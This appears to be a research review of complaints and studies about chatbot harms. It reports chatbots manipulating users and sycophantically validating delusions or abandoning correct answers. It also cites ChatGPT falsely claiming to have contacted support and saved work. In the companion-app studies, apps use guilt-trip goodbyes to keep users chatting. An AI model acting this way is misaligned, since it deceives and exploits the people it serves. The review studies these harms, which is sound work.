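Most complaints about the general-purpose chatbots concern poor performance. Of the 32,302 risk mentions that Li and colleagues extracted, 58.4% are about validity and reliability, including invented facts, inconsistent answers and misunderstood requests. Accountability and transparency come next with 16.4%, followed by security and resilience with 9.3%. Safety, which includes psychological harm, accounts for 6.4%.

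The mix of categories differs between chatbots, and Li and colleagues call each chatbot's mix its "risk fingerprint". They compared the number of mentions in each category with the number expected if every chatbot had the same mix. They express the difference as a residual, and one above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be chance. ChatGPT has more mentions than expected for safety (a residual of 9.7), Gemini for privacy (3.7), Claude for security and resilience (7.8), and DeepSeek for both security and resilience (11.1) and privacy (5.3).

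These fingerprints are weak evidence of which chatbot is more dangerous. A residual concerns a chatbot's share of complaints in one category and does not account for how many people use it. The category names can also mislead. Claude's high value for "secure and resilient", for example, mostly reflects unstable service rather than hacking. Differences between users could explain part of the pattern, because programmers who depend on a chatbot all day will notice interruptions that an occasional user never sees. Li and colleagues treat the residuals as pointers and do not claim to explain what causes them.

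The largest collection needs similar caution because much of it has nothing to do with conversations. It includes 34,023 posts about the algorithms that assign and pay gig workers, and 23,241 about faulty smart devices and robots. Rowe and colleagues placed 82,024 posts, or 14% of the AI harm posts, under psychological distress, but 40,959 of these concern anxiety about jobs, society or existential threats from AI. The 14% figure therefore does not mean that chatbots distressed all those people.

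### Who starts the harmful exchange

Zhang and colleagues also classified the part that Replika played. They asked who had started the harmful behaviour, and whether Replika took part directly or only encouraged or allowed it. The two questions give four roles:

| | Replika takes part | Replika encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Replika starts it | *Perpetrator:* it insults the user without provocation | *Instigator:* it brings up smoking and calls it cool |
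| The user starts it | *Facilitator:* it offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily | *Enabler:* it responds with enthusiasm to a user's suicidal remark |

The roles are useful because they need different remedies. If the chatbot is a perpetrator, the developer can stop it from producing insults. An enabler may write nothing offensive, so the developer has to teach it when to object.

The roles are hard to assign from a screenshot. If a user baited Replika and captured only the last reply, Replika will appear to have started the exchange. The researchers give examples of the roles but no counts, so it is unclear whether Replika more often started harmful exchanges or went along with them.

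### What happened to the five labels

Sycophancy belongs mostly in the bottom row of that table, where the chatbot goes along with something the user started. Zhang and colleagues discuss it as "algorithmic conformity", a tendency to affirm a user's views uncritically even when they are harmful, but they don't include it among their 13 behaviours. They sort excerpts largely by subject, so agreement with a suicidal remark can count as self-harm and agreement with a bigoted remark as biased opinion. This means readers can't work out the total number of cases of agreement from the published table.

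The other labels met a similar fate:

| Label | Replika screenshots | NIST categories | Reddit-wide categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Depends on what Replika agreed with | "Safe" or "secure and resilient" | No heading |
| Manipulation | Its own behaviour, separate from control | Mostly company design choices, under "privacy" | Only in headings about media and recommender systems |
| Gaslighting | Part of manipulation | No main category | No heading |
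| Human-likeness | False claims about itself, under misinformation | "Deceptive anthropomorphism", under "accountable and transparent" | No heading |
| Refusal | Partly under disregard | No main category | A subcategory for over-censorship |

The NIST categories split sycophancy between safety and security. One user with ADHD wrote that when they said they couldn't do something, chatbots never questioned this and only tried to work around it. Another user wrote that Gemini will eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if someone insists. Li and colleagues classify the first complaint as reinforcement of negative behaviour, under safety, and the second as prompt injection, under security. Prompt injection usually means planting instructions that hijack a model, often in a web page or document. Repeating a false claim until the chatbot agrees exploits a much more ordinary weakness, and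 the two complaints arguably belong together.

None of the 59 headings in the Reddit-wide taxonomy names sycophancy, gaslighting, human-likeness or manipulation of a user by a chatbot. But Rowe and colleagues quote "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as an example of the concepts the model extracted, so users did write about at least one of these topics. They do not report which headings, if any, cover the posts behind that concept.

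The definitions in the appendix suggest where posts about a chatbot's flattery might go. The subcategory for addiction and dependency (19,100 posts) mentions "emotional validation loops", and the one for severe mental-health crises (5,393 posts) mentions "unmonitored emotional validation". Their parent category, psychological distress, mentions "toxic AI demeanor" and directly holds another 8,095 posts that fit no subcategory. The taxonomy records flattery mainly through its impact, and only when that impact is severe, so a post about it would be easiest to place if the writer had become dependent or seriously ill. If the chatbot had merely praised a bad business plan, the post might be under user frustration, factual errors or "Other".

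Complaints about sycophancy are not necessarily rare just because the taxonomy has no heading for them. The smallest of the 47 subcategories, which covers plagiarism and missing attribution, contains only 1,324 posts. Sycophancy may have disappeared when the model merged the concepts or fitted them into a limited number of headings. The team plans to release its summaries of the posts once a publisher accepts the paper. Searching the summaries for words such as "flattery", "agrees with everything" and "gaslighting" would give a first estimate of how common complaints about sycophancy are.

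The comparison with the MIT repository does not reveal this gap, just as it did not reveal the absence of human-likeness. The researchers counted the MIT subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation as fully covered by Reddit headings on scams, deepfakes and plagiarism. That subdomain is about malicious people who use AI against others, so the Reddit headings could cover it without including one for chatbots that manipulate their own users.

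Literature reviews are more likely to include manipulation as a separate category. For *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed academic and news sources from 2024 and 2025 and identified 11 groups of harm, including "emotional manipulation". Their list shows that researchers and journalists consider manipulation a distinct problem, but it doesn't measure how often users report it.

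### Complaints to a regulator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, stores complaints about companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement, and uses them to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud. Journalists obtained some of these complaints through public-records requests. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly one year. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints about AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

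Many of the complaints concern ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel, usage limits and customer service that never replies. Some people had confused unrelated cryptocurrency services with xAI. The numbers are very small compared with the 700 million weekly users OpenAI then claimed for ChatGPT, so they cannot show how common any harm is. Neither outlet could verify the complaints, and neither sorted them into a taxonomy.

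Their value lies in the detail. Gizmodo printed eight complaints, and three of them speak of gaslighting, each in a different sense:

- A person in Pennsylvania with a chronic illness wrote that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have contacted human support and saved their work, when it had done neither.
- A complaint from Washington state describes a user whom ChatGPT assured for much of an hour that they were not hallucinating. It then suggested that its own assurances might have been hallucinations.
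- A person in North Carolina accused the company, as well as the chatbot, of stealing their ideas and lying about it.

A fourth complaint describes something close to gaslighting without using the word. A person in Florida had come to see ChatGPT as a source of intimacy and spiritual guidance, and later realised that the system had generated the whole experience. They wrote that this made them question their own perception, intuition and identity, and that they felt manipulated by its human-like responses. A keyword search for "gaslighting" would miss this complaint, though it would find the one from North Carolina, which makes an accusation of theft. The Florida complaint would also be hard to put under a single label, because it describes human-likeness as the means of manipulation and self-doubt as the result.

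Some complainants cite ChatGPT's statements about itself as proof. One said that it had admitted to being programmed to deceive users, and the person in Pennsylvania said that it had admitted to putting the brand before customers. Such statements are poor evidence of how a company designed its product, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may also agree with an accusation. Sycophancy could therefore produce apparent evidence of manipulation. ChatGPT may also have helped to write some complaints, such as the one from Washington, which ends with a claim to be testimony "from within the system itself".

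Who receives a complaint probably affects its wording too. In one complaint that FedScoop (2025) published, a person objects that search engines could index shared ChatGPT conversations and cites the section of the FTC Act on deceptive and unfair business practices. People writing to a consumer-protection agency have good reason to describe a harm as deception by a company. A user whose chatbot praised them too much has no obvious law to cite and may never complain.

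Chat logs would settle some of these questions. The Washington complaint gives the conversation's date, length (57 minutes) and number of exchanges (71), which might be enough for OpenAI to find the log if it knew whose account to search. Gizmodo had only the redacted text of the complaint.

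## Manipulation and persuasion

A person in Florida told the FTC that ChatGPT's human-like responses had manipulated them. Whether the responses count as manipulation depends on the test used, and researchers use several that can give different results for the same message.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it uses threats or other incentives that a person cannot resist.

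They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client's body in the same conversation, and a chatbot can do both in one paragraph.

### Five tests and one goodbye

When a user says she is logging off, a companion chatbot might reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) took this line from their audit of real apps and used it in experiments for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Many people would call it a guilt trip. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four properties that could make it manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Other definitions depend on whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning.

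A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training. A chatbot therefore has an incentive to plead with users to stay if the company rewarded it for longer conversations and pleading makes conversations longer. It has no such incentive if it only learned to imitate dialogue, because keeping users online didn't affect its reward. The company's own interest in long sessions gives it a reason to reward them in training, but doesn't show that it did.

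Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about a mind. One proposal they review requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The chatbot could have said goodbye, and it can observe whether another message arrives, but nobody can tell from one reply whether it foresaw the result. A chatbot that changed its pleas according to which ones had kept the user online before would be better evidence of intent.

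Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The plea is blatant, so it is not covert unless a concealed purpose counts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That objective could be a target for session length.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence a person notices but does not agree to is coercion. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and a user faced with the goodbye guilt trip can still close the app. By this account, an open guilt trip is neither covert nor coercive, yet it is one of the first things people mean by "manipulative". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

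The plea "I need you" bypasses the user's reasoning only if "bypass" is defined broadly. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from bioethics between influence that works outside a person's awareness and influence that works against their better judgement by stirring an emotion they are aware of. The plea stirs guilt, so it is the second kind. Their definition includes it, but a definition that requires influence outside awareness would not. The plea probably also misrepresents the chatbot, which is a separate reason to call it manipulation.

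El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the process of manipulation from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation disregards a person's ability to decide for themselves, so on their account it does some harm even if the user logs off at once. The outcome might be a lost minute or, if this happens every night, lost sleep. Under a test based on outcomes, identical words would therefore be classified differently depending on what followed. Such a test also requires deciding which changes are bad for people. Carroll and colleagues mention organ-donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations without giving anyone a new reason to register.

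### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. It has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Somebody takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
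4. This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, but an effect alone is enough for the second condition. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, offers a way to reconcile the two by interpreting "purposefully" as excluding manipulation by random chance. A systematic pattern would then count even without human-like planning.

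The harm condition excludes far more cases. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. If an app gets a user to stay online for one more minute, the user has a fair complaint, but the harm is probably too minor to fall under Article 5.

| Test | Is the plea manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if training rewarded longer conversations; doubtful if the chatbot only imitated dialogue |
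| Intent | Unclear from one reply; likelier if the chatbot adapts its pleas to what works |
| Covertness | No, unless a hidden commercial purpose counts |
| Bypassed reasoning | No on the strict version; yes if playing on a conscious emotion counts |
| Harmful outcome | Depends on what the user does next and what it costs her |
| EU ban | Very unlikely for a single plea; possible for a pattern that does significant harm |

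A coder who has only the user's report can assess covertness and perhaps the outcome. The incentive and the intent depend on how the company built the system, which the user cannot know.

### What happens after a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, users did so 11.5% to 23.2% of the time, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations.

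The researchers audited six popular companion apps, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics of emotional manipulation. Their agreement coefficients ranged from 0.91 to 1, but they had devised the categories themselves.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. The headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%. No actual user was trying to leave in the 1,200 goodbyes, although the abstract describes them as real. Replika's 31% is far above the roughly 1% of screenshots that Zhang and colleagues labelled as manipulation,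 partly because the audit looked only at the moment of leaving.

An experiment with 1,161 US adults then tested whether the tactics work. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards (mean) | Seconds spent afterwards (mean) |
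|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |

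The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit and was not part of the experiment. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so some replies seem to have been counted under two tactics.

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The abstract's "up to 14×" boost refers to messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and it sounds larger than it is because the baseline was about one message for every four people. The largest effect on time spent was just over 80 seconds.

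The guilt trip does not seem to have worked by making people feel guilty. Participants rated how they felt when the reply arrived, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words, and curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. The researchers also read 50 continued conversations per tactic. After the "I exist solely for you" reply, 54.2% of these participants answered politely and 20.8% pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

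One weakness is that the participants had not decided to leave. A pop-up told them that their time was up and that they would now send a farewell, so some may have been happy to carry on. But 75.4% of those whose conversations the researchers read repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that most were not staying for pleasure. A second experiment with 1,160 people found that the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond. These results don't show how repeated pleas affect someone who has used an app for a year.

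In the last experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 45.6 after a neutral goodbye, 70.0 after "I exist solely for you" and 73.8 after the restraint reply, but only 43.0 after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Participants rated that last reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, yet did not report being more likely to leave. Willingness to warn others followed the same pattern, so user complaints are likely to over-represent clumsy tactics and to miss the fear-of-missing-out reply, which kept people longest.

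### Persuasion by sheer quantity of information

A chatbot can also change minds by providing information rather than pleading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system, and instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

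| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics, about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

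The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

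In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased them by 6.6%.

Most of this influence did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. It is still unclear whether repeated conversations would add up to a larger effect.

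Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a reply full of relevant and accurate facts is rational persuasion however well it works, so out-persuading a debating champion is not manipulation in itself. A false claim, however, misrepresents information. Participants were bad at recognising when a persuader made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

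### Counting manipulative cues

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasive success. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. The investments and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they could commit real money, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

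The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The second talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was forbidden to deceive. The third read information cards that favoured one side.

A language model then checked every chatbot reply in the policy studies for eight cues:

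- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other groups
- creating doubt about the person's surroundings
- creating doubt about the person's own perception, which comes close to gaslighting
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. A covert goal alone can therefore produce some manipulative language. The 8.8% is not a rate for ordinary conversations, because few users ask for advice from a chatbot with a covert goal.

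More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, even though one used more manipulative cues. The instructions did matter in some other areas, such as health, where the instructed model reversed people's preferences more often than the uninstructed one or the cards. Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

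The outcome measure counts any change of mind, including one caused by good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

### How a chatbot comes to manipulate

The most familiar explanation is that the system is pursuing an engagement or sales goal. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video recommender that learns to draw people into long series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent. A companion app trained to maximise messages could similarly learn to delay goodbyes by pleading with users to stay.

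The audit's evidence for this is mixed. Flourish, which did not sell premium features at the time, never pleaded. But Chai, which carried advertising and sold premium features, pleaded less than half as often as Replika, which carried no advertising. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of business model from other differences between them.

An operator can also instruct the model to manipulate users. The DeepMind experiment shows how much difference a prompt can make. On Character.AI, which advertises millions of user-created characters, the instruction might come from another user who created a possessive boyfriend character, with no involvement from the company's product team.

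Some chatbot manipulation may be imitation of training data, which includes novels and internet text in which people manipulate each other. Carroll and colleagues note that such passages are difficult to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. In the farewell experiment, the restraint reply began with the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm, which reads like role-play fiction and seems unlikely to be something a product team requested.

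Finally, companies train chatbots on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of replies more common. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without constraints, this training rewards any means of winning approval. For example, a model might learn to sound authoritative when it is wrong, because confident answers fool the raters. This explanation fits flattery well, but it fits clingy goodbyes less well, since people who read them said they would be more likely to abandon the app.

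De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these routes produced the replies in their audit, and whether designers knew how common such replies were. The remedy depends on the route, because deleting a line from a prompt won't help if the model learned to plead because training rewarded it.

### Can there be manipulation without intent?

One objection to this vocabulary is that manipulation is something people do on purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition from the philosophical literature that begins with "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions. Perhaps a chatbot that repeats a line from a novel isn't guilt-tripping anybody, just as a parrot that has learned to say "don't leave me" isn't. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, noting that if intent is irrelevant, a system that tries a harmful tactic once, by accident, while exploring different actions in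 training would count as manipulative.

The best reply is that if a chatbot's reward goes up whenever a plea keeps somebody online, training will make pleas more common and favour the ones that work. The result resembles a deliberate strategy even if no engineer asked for it and the model plans nothing. The parrot comparison fails here because nobody trains the parrot to keep its visitors in the room. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of learned manipulation to arise this way, and changing the reward could prevent it.

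The reply doesn't cover every case because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system may never act on an incentive, and may behave manipulatively without one. When a chatbot's plea is copied from fiction, it makes more sense to ask whether the company is being manipulative. Carroll and colleagues cite an argument that a person can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they intend some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That description would fit a company that pursues longer sessions and never checks what its chatbot writes to people who are trying to leave.

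### Dark patterns

Calling a chatbot's behaviour a "dark pattern" blames its design rather than the chatbot itself. The term originally described tricks on websites, such as making subscriptions easy to start and hard to cancel. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) applies it to conversation. The three work at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights non-profit. They define dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine a user's autonomy or well-being, so a design choice can count as a dark pattern before it has harmed anyone.

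Their method is deductive, according to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council. They took patterns that researchers had documented in other digital products and asked how each might carry over to chatbots, especially those that offer friendship or emotional support. Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary* reports that this produced a list of 37 patterns, and that the chatbots examined included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes the patterns as ways to keep people paying, sharing data and chatting.

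This taxonomy is top-down and starts from known tricks, whereas De Freitas and colleagues derived their six tactics from chatbot replies. A top-down approach is less likely to find behaviour that has no precedent on websites, such as a chatbot describing itself grabbing the user by the arm. Coders also have many more category boundaries to disagree over with 37 patterns than with six.

*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, presents an automated test for dark patterns. Its categories include sneaking (slipping in something the user did not ask for), sycophancy and tactics for retaining users. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, which makes it easy to compare many models on the same prompts. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice and definition of patterns may reflect their own perspectives. Treating sycophancy as a dark pattern is one such choice, because a chatbot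 might flatter people without benefiting its provider.

Akbulut and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind cannot show whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on how a person responds. The farewell experiments support this objection. A benchmark could count "I exist solely for you" and "I want to say one more thing" as one retention tactic each, but people sent almost four times as many messages after the second.

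## Excessive agreeableness

In ordinary use, sycophancy means insincere praise of someone powerful for the flatterer's own benefit. AI researchers mostly leave motive out of their definitions. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a chatbot's replies, because researchers can seldom observe intent. This avoids the dispute about intent that complicates defining manipulation, but it doesn't settle which replies are sycophantic.

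The survey's category of "over-accommodation" put agreement and flattery together. At least four behaviours go by the name of sycophancy, and a coder needs different information to recognise each one. The examples here are invented:

| Behaviour | Example | What a coder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way on facts | The chatbot gives the right boiling point, then drops it when the user objects | The correct answer |
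| Praising poor work | It calls a clumsy short story ready to publish | How good the story is |
| Taking the user's side in a conflict | It tells a man that he was right to read his partner's messages | The partner's side, and a moral standard |
| Validating a false belief | It treats a user's idea that strangers are sending him coded messages as a discovery | That the belief is false, and that he holds it seriously |

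A chatbot can validate a false belief and elaborate on it from the first message, whereas giving way on facts means abandoning a right answer it has already given. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, found descriptions of such validation in 50 of 102 user and family reports that involved delusions.

Some evidence suggests that these behaviours are also separate inside the model. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could increase or decrease a model's agreement without changing its praise, and vice versa. They also cite an experiment in which validating language mainly made a chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. Training a chatbot to gush less might therefore do little to stop it from telling people only what supports their views.

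### Where experts disagree

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and sorted them by two questions. Does the chatbot respond to the user's position or to the user as a person? And does it do so openly or through tone, framing and omission? The numbers in this table are papers, and one paper can appear in several cells:

| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
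|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Endorses an error (44) | Adopts the user's opinion (30) | Gives praise or flattery (12) | Endorses an emotional reaction, warranted or not (11) |
| Implicit | Carries on without correcting an error (11) | Selects or hedges information in the user's favour (16) | Defers, or lowers its standards (1) | Avoids feedback that might upset the user (5) |

Researchers have concentrated on open agreement with factual mistakes because it is the easiest behaviour to test. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) complained that existing classifications overlooked agreement with a user's feelings.

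Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). All had published on sycophancy or a related topic, and 47 had written one of the reviewed papers. Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed on what it is.

Experts rated switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back as the most sycophantic behaviour. Unwarranted praise also scored high, with a mean of 1.74. Behaviour directed at the user's position scored about the same whether it was open (1.13) or subtle (1.20). When the behaviour was directed at the person, open forms averaged 1.15 and subtle ones only 0.14, close to neutral. Many experts would therefore not call a chatbot sycophantic for leaving out criticism that might hurt, even though a user might then submit a bad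 job application that the criticism could have improved.

A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average across all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.96, but averaging that many people gives a stable result even when individuals differ widely. Two coders are too few for averaging to have this effect, so a project with two coders needs a codebook that states which of the behaviours count.

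### How training on approval produces agreement

Most of the experts (88.7%) agreed that the main cause is training on human preferences, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, it works like this:

1. A company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes replies to a large number of prompts.
3. Reward signals score the replies. A signal may reflect correctness, safety or how much people like a reply.
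4. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without anyone asking it to. If people give slightly higher ratings to replies that agree with them, each round of training on those ratings strengthens agreement along with quality. Someone with a mistaken belief may also rate a reply as accurate when it repeats that belief.

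How much this matters depends on the weight of approval in the total score. Suppose a company combines two signals, with a weight *w* on approval:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\times\text{quality} + w\times\text{approval}$$

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest critique gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.95. If approval has a weight of 0.1 and quality has the rest, the critique scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.64. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70. The ranking switches when approval has a weight of 0.4, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns from this example, even if users' tastes stay the same. Real training uses more signals and far more examples, but involves the same kind of trade-off.

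### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

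OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. It said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

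According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the same kind of shift as in the business-plan example.

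OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and asking users whether they like a chatbot is a poor way to detect it, since sycophantic answers may be the reason they like it.

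A written rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the problem either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's model specification had an entire section on avoiding it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

The episode fits the theory of approval training well, but it was not a controlled test. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish figures on how often either version flattered users, or show how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes. Morrin and colleagues note that the harms in their reports mostly began in the second and third quarters of 2025, soon after the update, but add that this may only reflect growing use of chatbots. The update was also live for less than a week.

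### Measuring surrender under pushback

The usual test asks a chatbot factual questions, then objects to its answers with a message such as "I don't think that's right." The main result is the share of correct first answers that the chatbot abandons:

$$\text{surrender rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers changed to wrong ones after pushback}}{\text{correct first answers}}$$

Take two invented chatbots that each answer 200 questions and get 160 right:

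| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 40 of 160 (25%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 24 of 40 (60%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Correct after pushback | 144 of 200 (72%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |

B looks much less sycophantic, but the two chatbots end up almost equally accurate because B is also bad at correcting its mistakes. A chatbot that never changed its mind would have a perfect surrender rate of zero, so the surrender rate should be reported alongside the correction rate.

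Some answers would also change if the user asked again, since chatbots don't always give the same reply twice. If A changed 8 of its 160 correct answers after a neutral "please check", its baseline would be 5%, and the objection would account for about 20 of the 25 percentage points.

A study summarised by Tech Policy Press found that including evidence in a prompt makes a model more likely to agree with the user, which is good only when the user is right. A chatbot can also give way gradually without reversing its answer. Over ten messages, "this is false" might soften into "experts mostly doubt this" and then "there are different views". A test for clear reversals would miss this change.

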